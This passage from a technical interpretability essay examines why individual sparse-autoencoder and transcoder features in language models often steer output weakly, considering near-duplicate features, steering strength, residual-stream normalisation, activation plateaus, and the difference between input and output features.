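Near-duplicate features within a dictionary can compensate for each other only if they have similar decoder directions and are active on the same tokens. If feature $j$ is inactive on the tokens where feature $i$ is active, it can't compensate when an experimenter removes $i$.

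Features at different layers can also be redundant. Suppose feature $i$ at layer 7 and feature $j$ at layer 12 are both active on a token, and add $z_i d_i$ and $z_j d_j$ to its vector. They are redundant if these contributions point in roughly the same direction and $z_j$ would stay about the same if $z_i$ were set to zero. The second condition rules out cases where feature $j$ is active only because feature $i$ is.

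Near-duplicates within a dictionary often come from feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers found one feature for San Francisco in an SAE with a million features, two in one with 4 million, and eleven in one with 34 million. Those eleven features may not be redundant. If one responds to the city's weather and another to its baseball team, they will rarely be active on the same token, and neither can replace the other.

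### How common near-duplicates are

Dictionaries can contain many near-duplicate features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that deleting features until no two had a cosine similarity above 0.6 removed 29% of a dictionary for Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 41% of one for the image model CLIP ViT-B/16. Both dictionaries were trained without a penalty on similar features. With such a penalty, the same method produced no duplicates at any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9. The underlying models hadn't changed, so the duplicates came from how the dictionaries were trained and are weak evidence about whether the models themselves are redundant.

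Zhang and Wang looked at more than 600 SAEs and found that near-duplicates are concentrated among the features that account for most of the activation. In the median SAE, features in the top quarter by share of activation had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. In SAEs with the standard design, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features had at least one near-duplicate.

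It is less clear how often near-duplicates are active together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites earlier work in which they tended to be. Zhang and Wang's results are more mixed. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3% one feature's positions fell mostly within the other's. The remaining 63% or so presumably overlap in part. At least a fifth of the pairs, then, are active together too rarely for one feature to back up the other.

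Zhang and Wang also have a theoretical reason to expect separation. If two features had the same encoder weights, they would activate equally on the same tokens, and training could merge them into one feature with decoder direction $d_i + d_j$. Merging them would lower the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction. Training should therefore remove duplicates that are active together and leave those with different triggers.

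This works well if the penalty counts active features, but less well if it sums their activations, as in the transcoder objective of Dunefsky and colleagues. If every decoder direction must have length 1, a feature that replaces two near-identical ones needs about twice the activation, so merging the two barely lowers the penalty. Whether a dictionary contains true backups may therefore depend on which penalty was used to train it.

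Splitting does seem to divide a feature's steering influence. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, argue that similar features often have similar steering influence, even when the usual statistics for choosing features rank some of them low. They replaced some of the chosen features with close neighbours of the best ones, keeping the total number fixed. Success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but by less than two percentage points in 19 of them. Because they were steering large sets of features, the results don't show how much influence a single feature loses to its neighbours.

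### Five coffee features in one layer

In their coffee study, Ronge and colleagues examined near-identical features in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model. They used Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs on the model's residual stream with about 32,000 features at each layer. At layer 18 they found five features with descriptions that mention coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance".

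To test whether the features differed, they chose ten words or phrases to fit each description. The café culture list included "Urban roast bar", and the drinks list included "Cold brew". If the descriptions captured real differences, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own list. After rescaling, the matching feature had the strongest response on only two of the five lists.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that nobody could tell these features apart by their activations, with one exception. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded mainly to tokens after "cup of" or "drank". It activated on "cup of poison" but not on the word "coffee" alone.

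The other four are good candidates for near-duplicates because they activate on much the same words. But the comparison covers only their activations, not their decoder directions, so they might still write quite different vectors to the residual stream.

A shared description is weak evidence that features are duplicates. Three features at layers 6, 19 and 29 share the description "references to coffee", but they differ in their activation patterns and their effects under steering. The one at layer 29 responds to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues steered it strongly downwards on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

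### The same information at several layers

Across all 32 layers, Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features whose descriptions mention coffee. This count may overstate the redundancy, because the SAEs were trained on the residual stream, which carries every earlier contribution forward. If an early layer adds a representation of coffee once, the SAE at each later layer can learn its own feature for it, so the 150 features could reflect only a handful of contributions.

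Measurements of how long features persist have the same problem. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared SAEs at adjacent layers. In the later layers of GPT-2 small, 60–70% of features persisted from one layer to the next, and in Gemma-2-2B more than 95% did. They counted a cosine similarity of 0.3 as a match, far below the 0.7 that Zhang and Wang require. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study that also found that most residual-stream features change relatively little across layers. Because the residual stream is a running sum, its features should persist whether or not any layer repeats another's work.

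Dictionaries that cover only what one layer adds, such as transcoders, would give better evidence. A researcher could look for transcoder features at different layers that are active on the same token, have similar decoder directions, and don't depend on one another.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe one pair that comes close. Gemma-2-2B has transcoder features at layers 18 and 20 that both respond to the word "all". The researchers traced each feature's inputs on the prompt "The team completed all". The layer-18 feature got +60.67 from the embedding of "all" (the token's starting vector), and its next largest input was +8.39. The layer-20 feature got +8.91 from the embedding and +8.03 from the layer-18 feature.

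So the two features form a chain. Removing the layer-18 feature would take away one of the layer-20 feature's two largest inputs and might stop it from activating, which makes the layer-20 feature a poor backup. Turning up the layer-18 feature should also turn up the layer-20 feature, so a chain like this ought to increase the effect of steering a single feature.

Even that may not reach the output. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that dependence isn't always transitive, and borrows an example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. But the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. In the same way, the layer-20 feature can depend on the layer-18 feature, and the output on the layer-20 feature, without the output depending on the layer-18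 feature.

Duplication across layers may still be widespread, but the best-documented pair in the paper isn't an example of it, and counts of similar residual-stream features can't establish it.

### Removing one of three

A model small enough to calculate by hand shows what redundancy does predict. Suppose three like features all promote rivers, and the probability that a continuation mentions a river is

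$$p = \sigma(-6 + 4n), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $n$ is the number of these features that are active at normal strength. On text about rivers all three are active, and $p$ is 0.998. With one removed it is 0.88, with two removed 0.12, and with all three removed 0.002.

A researcher who removed the features one at a time would see the probability drop by about 0.12 each time. The three drops add up to 0.35, although the features together account for nearly all of the probability. This is the most convincing case for the redundancy argument, and it supports testing features in groups.

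The size of the drop also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. Each removal lowers the log-odds, the number inside the sigmoid, by 4. The effect on the probability is small only because the sigmoid is flat near 1.

Cho and colleagues found a similar contrast in real models. When they removed SAE features that respond to a single word, that word's logit fell significantly more than it did for comparison features in 178 of 208 layers, counting each combination of model and SAE set separately. But the word's rank among all possible tokens, read with the logit lens at the same layer, often hardly moved. With Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B, the rank stayed within twice its earlier value for 97.7% of features. They call such features "locally redundant" because other features at that layer still supply the word. The measure is lenient, since a word that ranked first could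 drop several places and still count as recovered.

The result varied between dictionaries. On Gemma-3-1B, the rank recovered for 90.8% of features from Gemma Scope and for 68.4% of features from another set of SAEs. Both dictionaries were for the same model, so at least part of what looks like redundancy in the model comes from the dictionary.

### Causes that hide one another

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. If two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, neither stone made the difference, because the window would have broken without it. Mueller argues that interpretability has this problem because it relies on counterfactual tests. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition, under which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have occurred with the cause and would not have occurred without it. When several causes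 are each sufficient, the second condition fails for all of them, so a method that removes one component at a time will systematically miss them.

*Skill Path* (2024), which looks for the circuits behind language skills, responds to redundancy by intervening on all the paths through a circuit at once, so that testing one cause can't obscure another. Golimblevskaia and colleagues propose testing groups of features for much the same reason.

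But overdetermination is a problem for Lewis's second condition, which concerns removing the cause. The first condition requires that the effect occur when the cause is present, and sufficient causes meet it. For example, a single stone thrown at an intact window will break it.

### Turning one feature up

FADE uses removal only as the baseline for its steering runs. Few of its random sentences have anything to do with rivers, so a river feature and its duplicates are mostly inactive on them. Removing a feature changes nothing on text where it is already inactive.

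In the toy model, all three features are inactive on neutral text and $p$ is 0.002. Adding one feature at normal strength raises $p$ to 0.12. Adding the same feature at triple strength raises it to 0.998, the same as if all three were active. The two duplicates don't reduce the effect because they are inactive, so the added feature isn't repeating anything they already contribute.

Stronger redundancy makes steering work even better. Suppose each feature adds 12 to the log-odds instead of 4, so that any one of them is enough. Removing any two of the three then never lowers $p$ below 0.998 on text about rivers. On neutral text, one feature at normal strength also gives 0.998. These features are fully redundant, and each would still get a nearly perfect FADE score.

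This argument comes from a toy model, not an experiment, but two experiments are consistent with it. Zhang and Wang studied two features in an SAE for Pythia-160M, one active mainly on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the features were active together only 7 times, out of 316 and 57 total activations. They then added each decoder direction, scaled to the same length, on 18 prompts where both features were naturally silent. Both additions raised the logit of the same target word, by 0.56 and 0.61 on average, which multiplies its odds by about 1.8. Each feature had a modest effect on the output despite having a near-duplicate.

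Ronge and colleagues' main coffee feature had a more obvious effect. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", Llama 3.1 8B normally wrote about margaritas and mojitos. When they steered this layer-18 feature with a coefficient of 2, the model wrote about coffee, even though there were four similar features in the same layer and others elsewhere. Cho and colleagues, using the same model and the same family of SAEs, found that removing a feature rarely changed a word's rank. The two teams tested different features, but together their results suggest that amplifying a feature can have a large effect even when removing it has little.

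Steering the coffee feature downwards also worked. Given a prompt about a part of the Swedish breakfast that comes from Brazil, the model normally answered with Arabica coffee. With a coefficient of −2, it wrote about a "100% natural" health product instead. This is compatible with redundancy, because subtracting a multiple of a decoder direction can remove more than the feature's own contribution. If the other coffee features write in similar directions, the subtraction can also cancel part of theirs.

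The difference between transcoders and residual-stream SAEs also matters mainly for turning features down. When an experimenter adds a feature from either one on neutral text, they add a vector to the residual stream at some layer. If SAE features steer better in this case, the reason must be the vector's length, its direction, or the layer where it is added.

### How small a share would have to be

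Redundancy can still explain weak steering in one case, which is when a feature normally supplies only a small share of the evidence for a concept. To see how small, suppose $m$ like features share the work equally and together add 12 to the log-odds, as the three features did. If only one of them is active, at $M$ times its normal strength, then

$$p = \sigma\!\left(-6 + \frac{12M}{m}\right)$$

With all $m$ features active at normal strength, $p$ is 0.998 whatever $m$ is. The effects of removing or adding a single feature are as follows:

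| Features sharing the work | One removed, text about rivers | One added at normal strength, neutral text | One added at 10 times | One added at 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.02 |

If ten features share a function, removing one has almost no visible effect, but far more would have to share it for strong steering to have little effect. A FADE score of 0.02, typical of the transcoder features, would require about 270 features sharing the function if the largest steering factor was 50, and about 54 if it was 10. The real number would be higher, because FADE's factors multiply a feature's largest activation, which is usually well above its normal level.

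These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, because a real model doesn't respond linearly to ever larger additions, and very strong steering can wreck the text before the concept appears. But they do show that duplicates can explain the small effects only if each feature's share is tiny, perhaps one or two percent or less.

Shares that small are conceivable. Gemma-2-2B has 26 MLPs, and if each contributed equally to a concept through five equally important features, any one feature would supply 1/130 of the total. But the few contributions that Golimblevskaia and colleagues report are very unequal. The largest input to the layer-18 "all" feature was seven times as large as the next largest. These are inputs to a feature, not effects on the output, but if the effects are similarly uneven, some features should have large shares and steer well.

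If ten features in one layer have the same decoder direction and similar activations, steering all of them at normal strength adds nearly the same vector as steering one at ten times normal strength. The group would then score higher than one feature at normal strength simply because the added vector is larger. For a group to have an effect that one strongly steered feature can't, its members must write in different directions, act at different layers, or respond to different tokens.

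Researchers could measure these shares directly. CircuitLens estimates a feature's contribution to the logit of each generated token by multiplying the feature's activation by the effect of its decoder direction on that logit. Dividing this by the sum of all positive contributions to the same logit would give the feature's share. If redundancy explains the low scores, features with larger shares should have higher FADE scores, at least when researchers steer them all equally hard. If features with large shares also score near zero, something other than redundancy must explain the low scores.

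## How far one feature can push the output

A feature can also score near zero because steering it adds too little to the residual stream. This can happen even when the feature has no duplicates, and we can check part of this explanation with simple arithmetic.

### From activation to logit

Golimblevskaia and colleagues give a formula for the logit contributions that CircuitLens estimates. In the notation used so far, a feature's contribution to the logit of token $y$ is

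$$c_y = z_i\,(d_i \cdot J\,u_y)$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation, the only factor that steering changes directly, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The vector $u_y$ is the unembedding matrix's column for token $y$, so it points in the direction that raises that token's logit. The Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how a small change to the residual stream just after the feature's layer would change the stream at the end of the model.

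Golimblevskaia and colleagues compute $J$ with the attention patterns, normalisation and activation functions fixed at their values on the given text. The estimate is therefore linear, so doubling the activation doubles the estimated contribution. It leaves out any effect of steering that comes from activating a later feature or changing where a later head attends. This is reasonable for small changes, but much less so for a steering factor of 50.

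Suppose a river feature has an activation of 8 and the term in brackets is 0.05 for the token "river". The feature then adds 0.4 to the token's logit, which multiplies the odds of "river" by about 1.5 if the other logits stay the same. If every logit rose by 0.4, the probabilities wouldn't change.

A contribution like this can be real and still invisible to FADE. Suppose "river" has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each of the 30 tokens in a neutral continuation, and steering adds the same amount to its logit every time:

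| Added to the logit of "river" | Probability at each token | Continuations with a river | FADE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 15% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 4% | 69% | 0.69 |

An experimenter would have to set this feature's activation to 40 to add 2, and to 120 to add 6. A transcoder feature that scores 0.02 might therefore score 0.69 if pushed only three times as hard.

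### Longer vectors are harder to turn

The length of a steering vector means little without the length of the vector it joins, because the model normalises the residual stream before each attention and MLP part and again before the logits. Many models use a form called RMSNorm:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{\sqrt{n}\;x}{\|x\|}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the vector, $g$ is a list of learned scales and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Dividing by $\|x\|$ removes the length, so only the direction of $x$ affects what comes next. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes the logits as a sum of contributions from every part of the model, all multiplied by the scale from the final normalisation. That scale shrinks as the stream vector gets longer, so a contribution of a given length affects the logits less.

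If steering adds a vector of length $w$ at right angles to a stream of length $r$, it turns the stream by $\arctan(w/r)$. On a stream of length 100, a vector of length 5 turns it by about 3 degrees, and a vector of length 30 turns it by about 17 degrees. Any part of the added vector that points along the stream changes only the stream's length, so normalisation removes its effect.

Strong steering also shrinks the original content of the stream. Adding a vector of length 500 turns the same stream by 79 degrees, and after normalisation the original content is a fifth of its former size. An even longer vector can hardly strengthen the concept further, but it keeps shrinking the rest of the context.

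The residual stream usually gets longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason: if $L$ contributions have length 1 and independent directions, their sum has length about $\sqrt{L}$. By the time the layer-21 MLP of Gemma-2-2B adds its output, the stream is the sum of 44 vectors. Under these assumptions, its length would be about 6.6, and an MLP output of length 1 would turn it by about 9 degrees.

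One feature supplies only part of that output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues note that about 13 transcoder features are active on each token at layer 21. If their contributions were equally long and at right angles to one another, each feature would turn the residual stream by about 2.4 degrees at its normal strength.

Real models differ from this picture. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the length of each layer's output with that of the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. They point out that later layers would need larger weights to keep the ratio steady as the stream grows, and that most training methods penalise large weights.

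*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that the stream's length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. The low transcoder scores came from Gemma-2-2B, so growth with depth may be only a modest handicap in that model.

The length of the residual stream also varies between tokens. Each layer receives a normalised vector, so it has no information about that length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) concludes that a layer's output can suit the stream's length only on average. A steering vector of fixed length has the same problem, so it changes the stream's direction much more on some tokens than on others.

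### The same factor in two dictionaries

An angle is therefore a better unit for steering than a multiple of an activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, steer by rotating the stream's vector $a$ through an angle $\alpha$ towards a direction $d$, without changing its length:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|}$$

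The vector $d_\perp$ is the part of $d$ at right angles to $a$. The printed examples use Gemma-2-9B with the prompt "The other day I met someone who". Turning the layer-2 vector 30 degrees towards poverty produced text about a man with no money for food, and turning it 20 degrees towards the feminine pole of a gender direction produced text about a woman with an engagement ring. These directions came from contrasting prompts, so a dictionary feature might need a different angle, but the examples give some idea of scale.

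If Golimblevskaia and colleagues scaled transcoder features by their largest activations, as FADE does with SAE features, the same factor would probably have turned the residual stream by a smaller angle for a transcoder feature than for an SAE feature. A transcoder's active features add up to one MLP's output, which is usually much shorter than the whole residual stream.

Suppose the stream has length 100. At its largest activation, an SAE feature contributes a vector of length 60 and a transcoder feature one of length 20. (These lengths are made up.) FADE's positive factors would then turn the stream as follows:

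| Factor | SAE feature | Transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31° | 11° |
| 10 | 81° | 63° |
| 50 | 88° | 84° |

If these features worked best at around 30 degrees, as the poverty direction does, the SAE feature would do well at a factor of 1. With these lengths, the transcoder feature would need a factor of about 3, but FADE doesn't test that factor. A factor of 1 would be too small and 10 too large, so the transcoder feature might score zero despite being just as good at steering.

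This could explain a good part of the gap between the two kinds of dictionary, but probably not all of it, since MLP features did worse than residual-stream features even when Gur-Arieh and colleagues matched steering strength. A direct comparison would steer transcoder and SAE features at the same layer, on the same prompts, through the same range of angles.

Even at equal angles, however, features from different dictionaries would affect the output by different amounts. Lee and Heimersheim found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that feature directions from SAEs with fewer active features per token had more influence on the output. The transcoder scores don't show this pattern. Layer 4, with at least 70 active features per token, scored higher than layer 12, with only about 6.

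### Small pushes that the model absorbs

If normalisation were the only factor, half the push would have about half the effect. Several experiments suggest that small pushes have even less effect than that.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually changed the activation for one prompt into the activation for another, just after the first layer. The output hardly changed for part of the way, then changed abruptly. These abrupt changes were absent in untrained models and became sharper with more training and in larger models.

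Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the same effect, called an activation plateau, by rotating vectors at layer 2 and recording how far the residual stream moved near the end of the model. Small rotations had little effect in any direction, but some directions were much more sensitive than others. The most responsive one changed next-token probabilities up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive.

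This caused them a problem, because they had planned to record the angle at which each direction's effect passed a common threshold. The least responsive directions never reached it, and the most responsive passed it almost at once. They therefore switched to a threshold that depends on the directions being tested. FADE's fixed set of steering factors has much the same weakness as their original threshold.

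They mainly wanted to know whether models respond more to their own features than to arbitrary directions. For pairs of directions, they compared the angle needed for each one alone with the angle needed for mixtures of the two. They summarised the result as an exponent, which is 2 if mixing makes no difference and higher if mixtures need a larger angle. The 33 most active features in an SAE at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B had an average exponent of 2.28, compared with 2.03 for random directions.

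The difference is statistically clear but small in practice. With an exponent of 2.28, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs about 4% more push than either alone, measured by the sine of the angle. Extending the formula to an even mixture of ten gives about 15% more. This effect is too weak to explain why a transcoder feature would fail to steer if training had blended several of the model's own features into it.

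In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) describe what happens beyond the plateau. They moved an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how quickly the output of the next few layers changed. Activations from real text were in regions where the output changed slowly, separated by barriers where it changed rapidly. They call these regions basins and argue that steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another.

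In one demonstration, researchers asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its response into the basin for refusals, and the model refused to answer. Steering towards refusal usually applies a weaker push at every token, so the amount of steering depends on the number of steered tokens as well as the strength of the push.

Researchers haven't settled why plateaus exist. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim favour error correction, in which the model removes the noise that comes from storing more features than it has dimensions. They also allow that training may have made the model robust, or that later layers may move unusual activations back towards the range that real text produces. Under any of these explanations, a feature can score near zero when steered below its threshold and score well when steered above it.

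### How much steering refusal features need

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured how much steering individual features need. They used residual-stream SAEs and one behaviour, refusing a request. For each feature $f$ they raised the steering coefficient $\alpha$ in steps from 0 to 20 and recorded the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refused, $B(\alpha, f)$. They define steerability as the smallest coefficient that raises this share by at least 10 percentage points:

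$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE with about 16,000 features, 88 of the 100 selected features reached the threshold. Of these, 23 first reached it at a coefficient of 2, 39 at 3, 25 at 5 and one at 10. Testing only at a coefficient of 1 would have found none of these features, and testing only at 2 would have missed about three quarters of them.

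The other 12% were out of range, a share that rose to 27% at layer 22. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, it was 3% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36, close to the output. Khan and colleagues read the raw text for the features out of range at layer 36 and found that a coefficient of −20 reduced refusals substantially. Those features did influence refusal, even though turning them up never produced the required rise.

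Khan and colleagues also asked whether the dictionary's weights could predict how much steering a feature needs. For each feature, they averaged the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. Features with closer neighbours tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings). The correlation was −0.288 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures cover only the features that reached the threshold.

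Their explanation is that adding $\alpha d_f$ also moves the stream by about $\alpha c$ along any neighbour whose cosine similarity with $d_f$ is $c$, which strengthens the effect if that neighbour also promotes refusal. The neighbours of easily steered features did point more towards refusal, with an average cosine similarity of 0.129 to a general refusal direction, against 0.038 for the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. This counts against the argument from redundancy, since near-duplicates seem to make a feature easier to turn up.

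The geometry ranks features but is still a poor predictor of the right coefficient. A regression predicting the size of $\alpha^*$ from the weights explained almost none of the variation. In Qwen3-8B the pattern partly reversed. Features with close neighbours were more likely to be out of range, and among those in range there was no correlation.

These results probably make steering look easier than it is for a typical feature. Khan and colleagues started with features that were active more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then discarded any that had too little effect on the model's next-token probabilities. The 12% of features that were out of range at layer 20 had already passed both filters. Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't describe a similar filter for effect, so many more of their features could need a very large push or have no useful effect at any strength.

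Measurement error works in the other direction, because some features may have passed the threshold earlier than recorded. The program that counted refusals looked for phrases such as "I cannot", and in a check on 160 responses it found only 57.5% of the refusals that a separate judge identified. The prompts were ones that a model might refuse anyway, so the results don't show that these features could introduce refusal into neutral text, which is closer to what FADE would require.

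Comparing coefficients across layers is even harder because the method description leaves the size of the push unclear. The equation adds $\alpha$ times the decoder direction, but Khan and colleagues imply when explaining the layer 24 results that the push also scales with the length of the residual stream, which they put at about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. If decoder directions have length 1, a coefficient of 3 at layer 22 turns the stream by at most about 2 degrees without this scaling and by about 72 degrees with it.

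### Too little, enough, too much

Text breaks down at high steering strengths, so experimenters can't overcome a threshold just by steering every feature as hard as possible. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues discarded about 24% of their measurements because the output was very short, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable. At layer 24, the text broke down over so much of the range of strengths that they left the layer out of their main analysis.

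Scores can fall again as steering gets stronger. The phrase-matching program agreed with the separate judge on 78% of responses overall but only 50% at a coefficient of 20, where much of the output was repetitive text with no refusal phrases. The dose-response curve usually starts flat, rises to a useful range, and then drops or becomes meaningless as the text turns repetitive.

The direction of the change also matters. Doubling an active feature moves the activation exactly as far as removing it, but in the opposite direction. Yet *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that Lindsey (2024) found that removing SAE features harmed a model's performance significantly more than doubling them. This is likely because, when a feature is active, the model's output often already leans towards the feature's concept, so doubling the feature can't push it much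 further.

Finlayson and colleagues show how much a fixed strength can reduce the effect of steering, even when the direction is good. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese using the difference between its average activations on the two languages. On 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia, the next token was Chinese 59% of the time with the unscaled vector, 68% with the best single strength, and 79% with the best strength chosen separately for each token. The share of clearly non-Chinese tokens was 17%, 11% and 4%, respectively.

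That last condition is an upper bound, because each strength is chosen by looking at the result. The paper's practical method sets the strength so that each activation lands at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. It reached 69% on Wikipedia and 78% on ordinary web text, where the single tuned strength reached 75%. These gains are for one vector with an obvious effect. A fixed factor used across thousands of features has to work despite differences between features as well as between tokens.

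Adding factors of 2, 3 and 5 to FADE's list would catch more features in their useful range, but it would also make high scores by chance more likely. Finlayson and colleagues tuned their single strength on 1,000 tokens and tested it on others. Likewise, choosing each feature's factor on one set of sentences and computing its score on another would allow a much finer search without inflating the score.

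## Features that detect and features that act

Changing the steering strength won't help if the feature doesn't influence the output, or influences it in a way that its description leaves out. This can happen because researchers usually choose features by what activates them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAE features as tools for developing language models, describes two common ways to find a feature to steer: comparing activations on text with and without the target property, and searching automatic descriptions. Both depend largely on the feature's inputs, and Liu and colleagues argue that activation statistics can rank useful steering features low.

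### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input text, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it generates. They score each feature for both roles using its logit-lens list $\ell$, the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most at the output.

For the input score, they take up to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the token with the highest activation in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also on the list:

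$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while they steer the feature with a factor of 10. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and compare it with the same quantity in a normal run:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

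$|V|$ is the vocabulary size, which is about 256,000 tokens for Gemma 2, so even a token ranked 1,000th keeps 99.6% of its probability in this formula. The output score is therefore very nearly the probability that steering gives to the most likely listed token.

Their example of an input feature is at layer 8. Its top listed tokens are all forms of "primary", and it has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. After the prompt "She saw a", strong steering makes the model repeat "school". Their example of an output feature is at layer 22. Its top listed tokens are forms of "hair", and it has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a well-chosen strength, the model writes about a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". At a higher strength, it repeats "hair".

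The "primary" feature does affect the output. Strong steering makes the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" often follows that word. Apparently the feature's direction carries information about which word the model is reading, and later layers use it to predict the next one. At a medium strength, the model wrote about a teacher. Arad and colleagues count this as no steering effect, but it may be a weaker form of the same effect.

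Some features that score high on both measures also produce words associated with their top listed token. Steering a feature with "contact" at the top of its list fills the text with "lenses", and steering one with "missions" at the top produces "statement". Arad and colleagues checked this pattern against word statistics from web text. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 tended to produce tokens that often occur next to their top listed token, regardless of output score.

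Transcoder features can also promote what follows the word that activates them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a layer-21 feature that activates on "on" and on certain verbs, and mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". They found that features at this layer often link a word to a predictable continuation, as in "apologize for". If the description mentions only "on", a judge looking for that concept will miss the feature's main effect. But such omissions probably don't explain most of the low transcoder scores, since the scores hardly changed when promoted tokens were added to the descriptions.

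### Where the output features are

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random SAE features at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

The rise in output scores fits the higher transcoder faithfulness at layer 25, though transcoder scores at the other late layers were uneven. It also fits the findings of Golimblevskaia and colleagues, who traced the influence of transcoder features on 15 newly generated tokens. Features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the output, and when they did, they usually affected only the next token. Some features in deeper layers influenced several tokens.

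The trend in output scores is partly due to how the score works, though, because the logit lens ignores later layers. An early feature could strongly affect tokens that are not on its list by acting through those layers, and its output score would still be near zero. Features in the middle layers that score low on both measures may be doing this. For example, the river feature that helps retrieve facts might promote "Mediterranean" after one prompt and "Atlantic" after another, even though neither is on its list.

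### What filtering improves

If output features are the ones that steer, discarding features with low output scores should raise the average result. Arad and colleagues had the model write up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared per text. For each feature, they chose the steering factor that best balanced this count with fluency.

With all features, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens per text. Discarding features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of all features and raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement. Restricting the test to later layers gave about 0.8, so roughly a third of the improvement comes from the choice of layers.

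This test is somewhat circular, because features get a high output score for promoting their listed tokens, and those same tokens are then counted in the test. *AxBench* (2025), on which SAEs had steered poorly, is more independent because a judge looks for a concept described in words. Arad and colleagues used its 1,000 pairs of concepts and SAE features from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned model Gemma-2-9B-it. The judge rates each output from 0 to 2 on the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. A model that only repeats "hair" scores badly on *AxBench* but might get full marks from FADE.

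| SAE features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as reported by AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as measured by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

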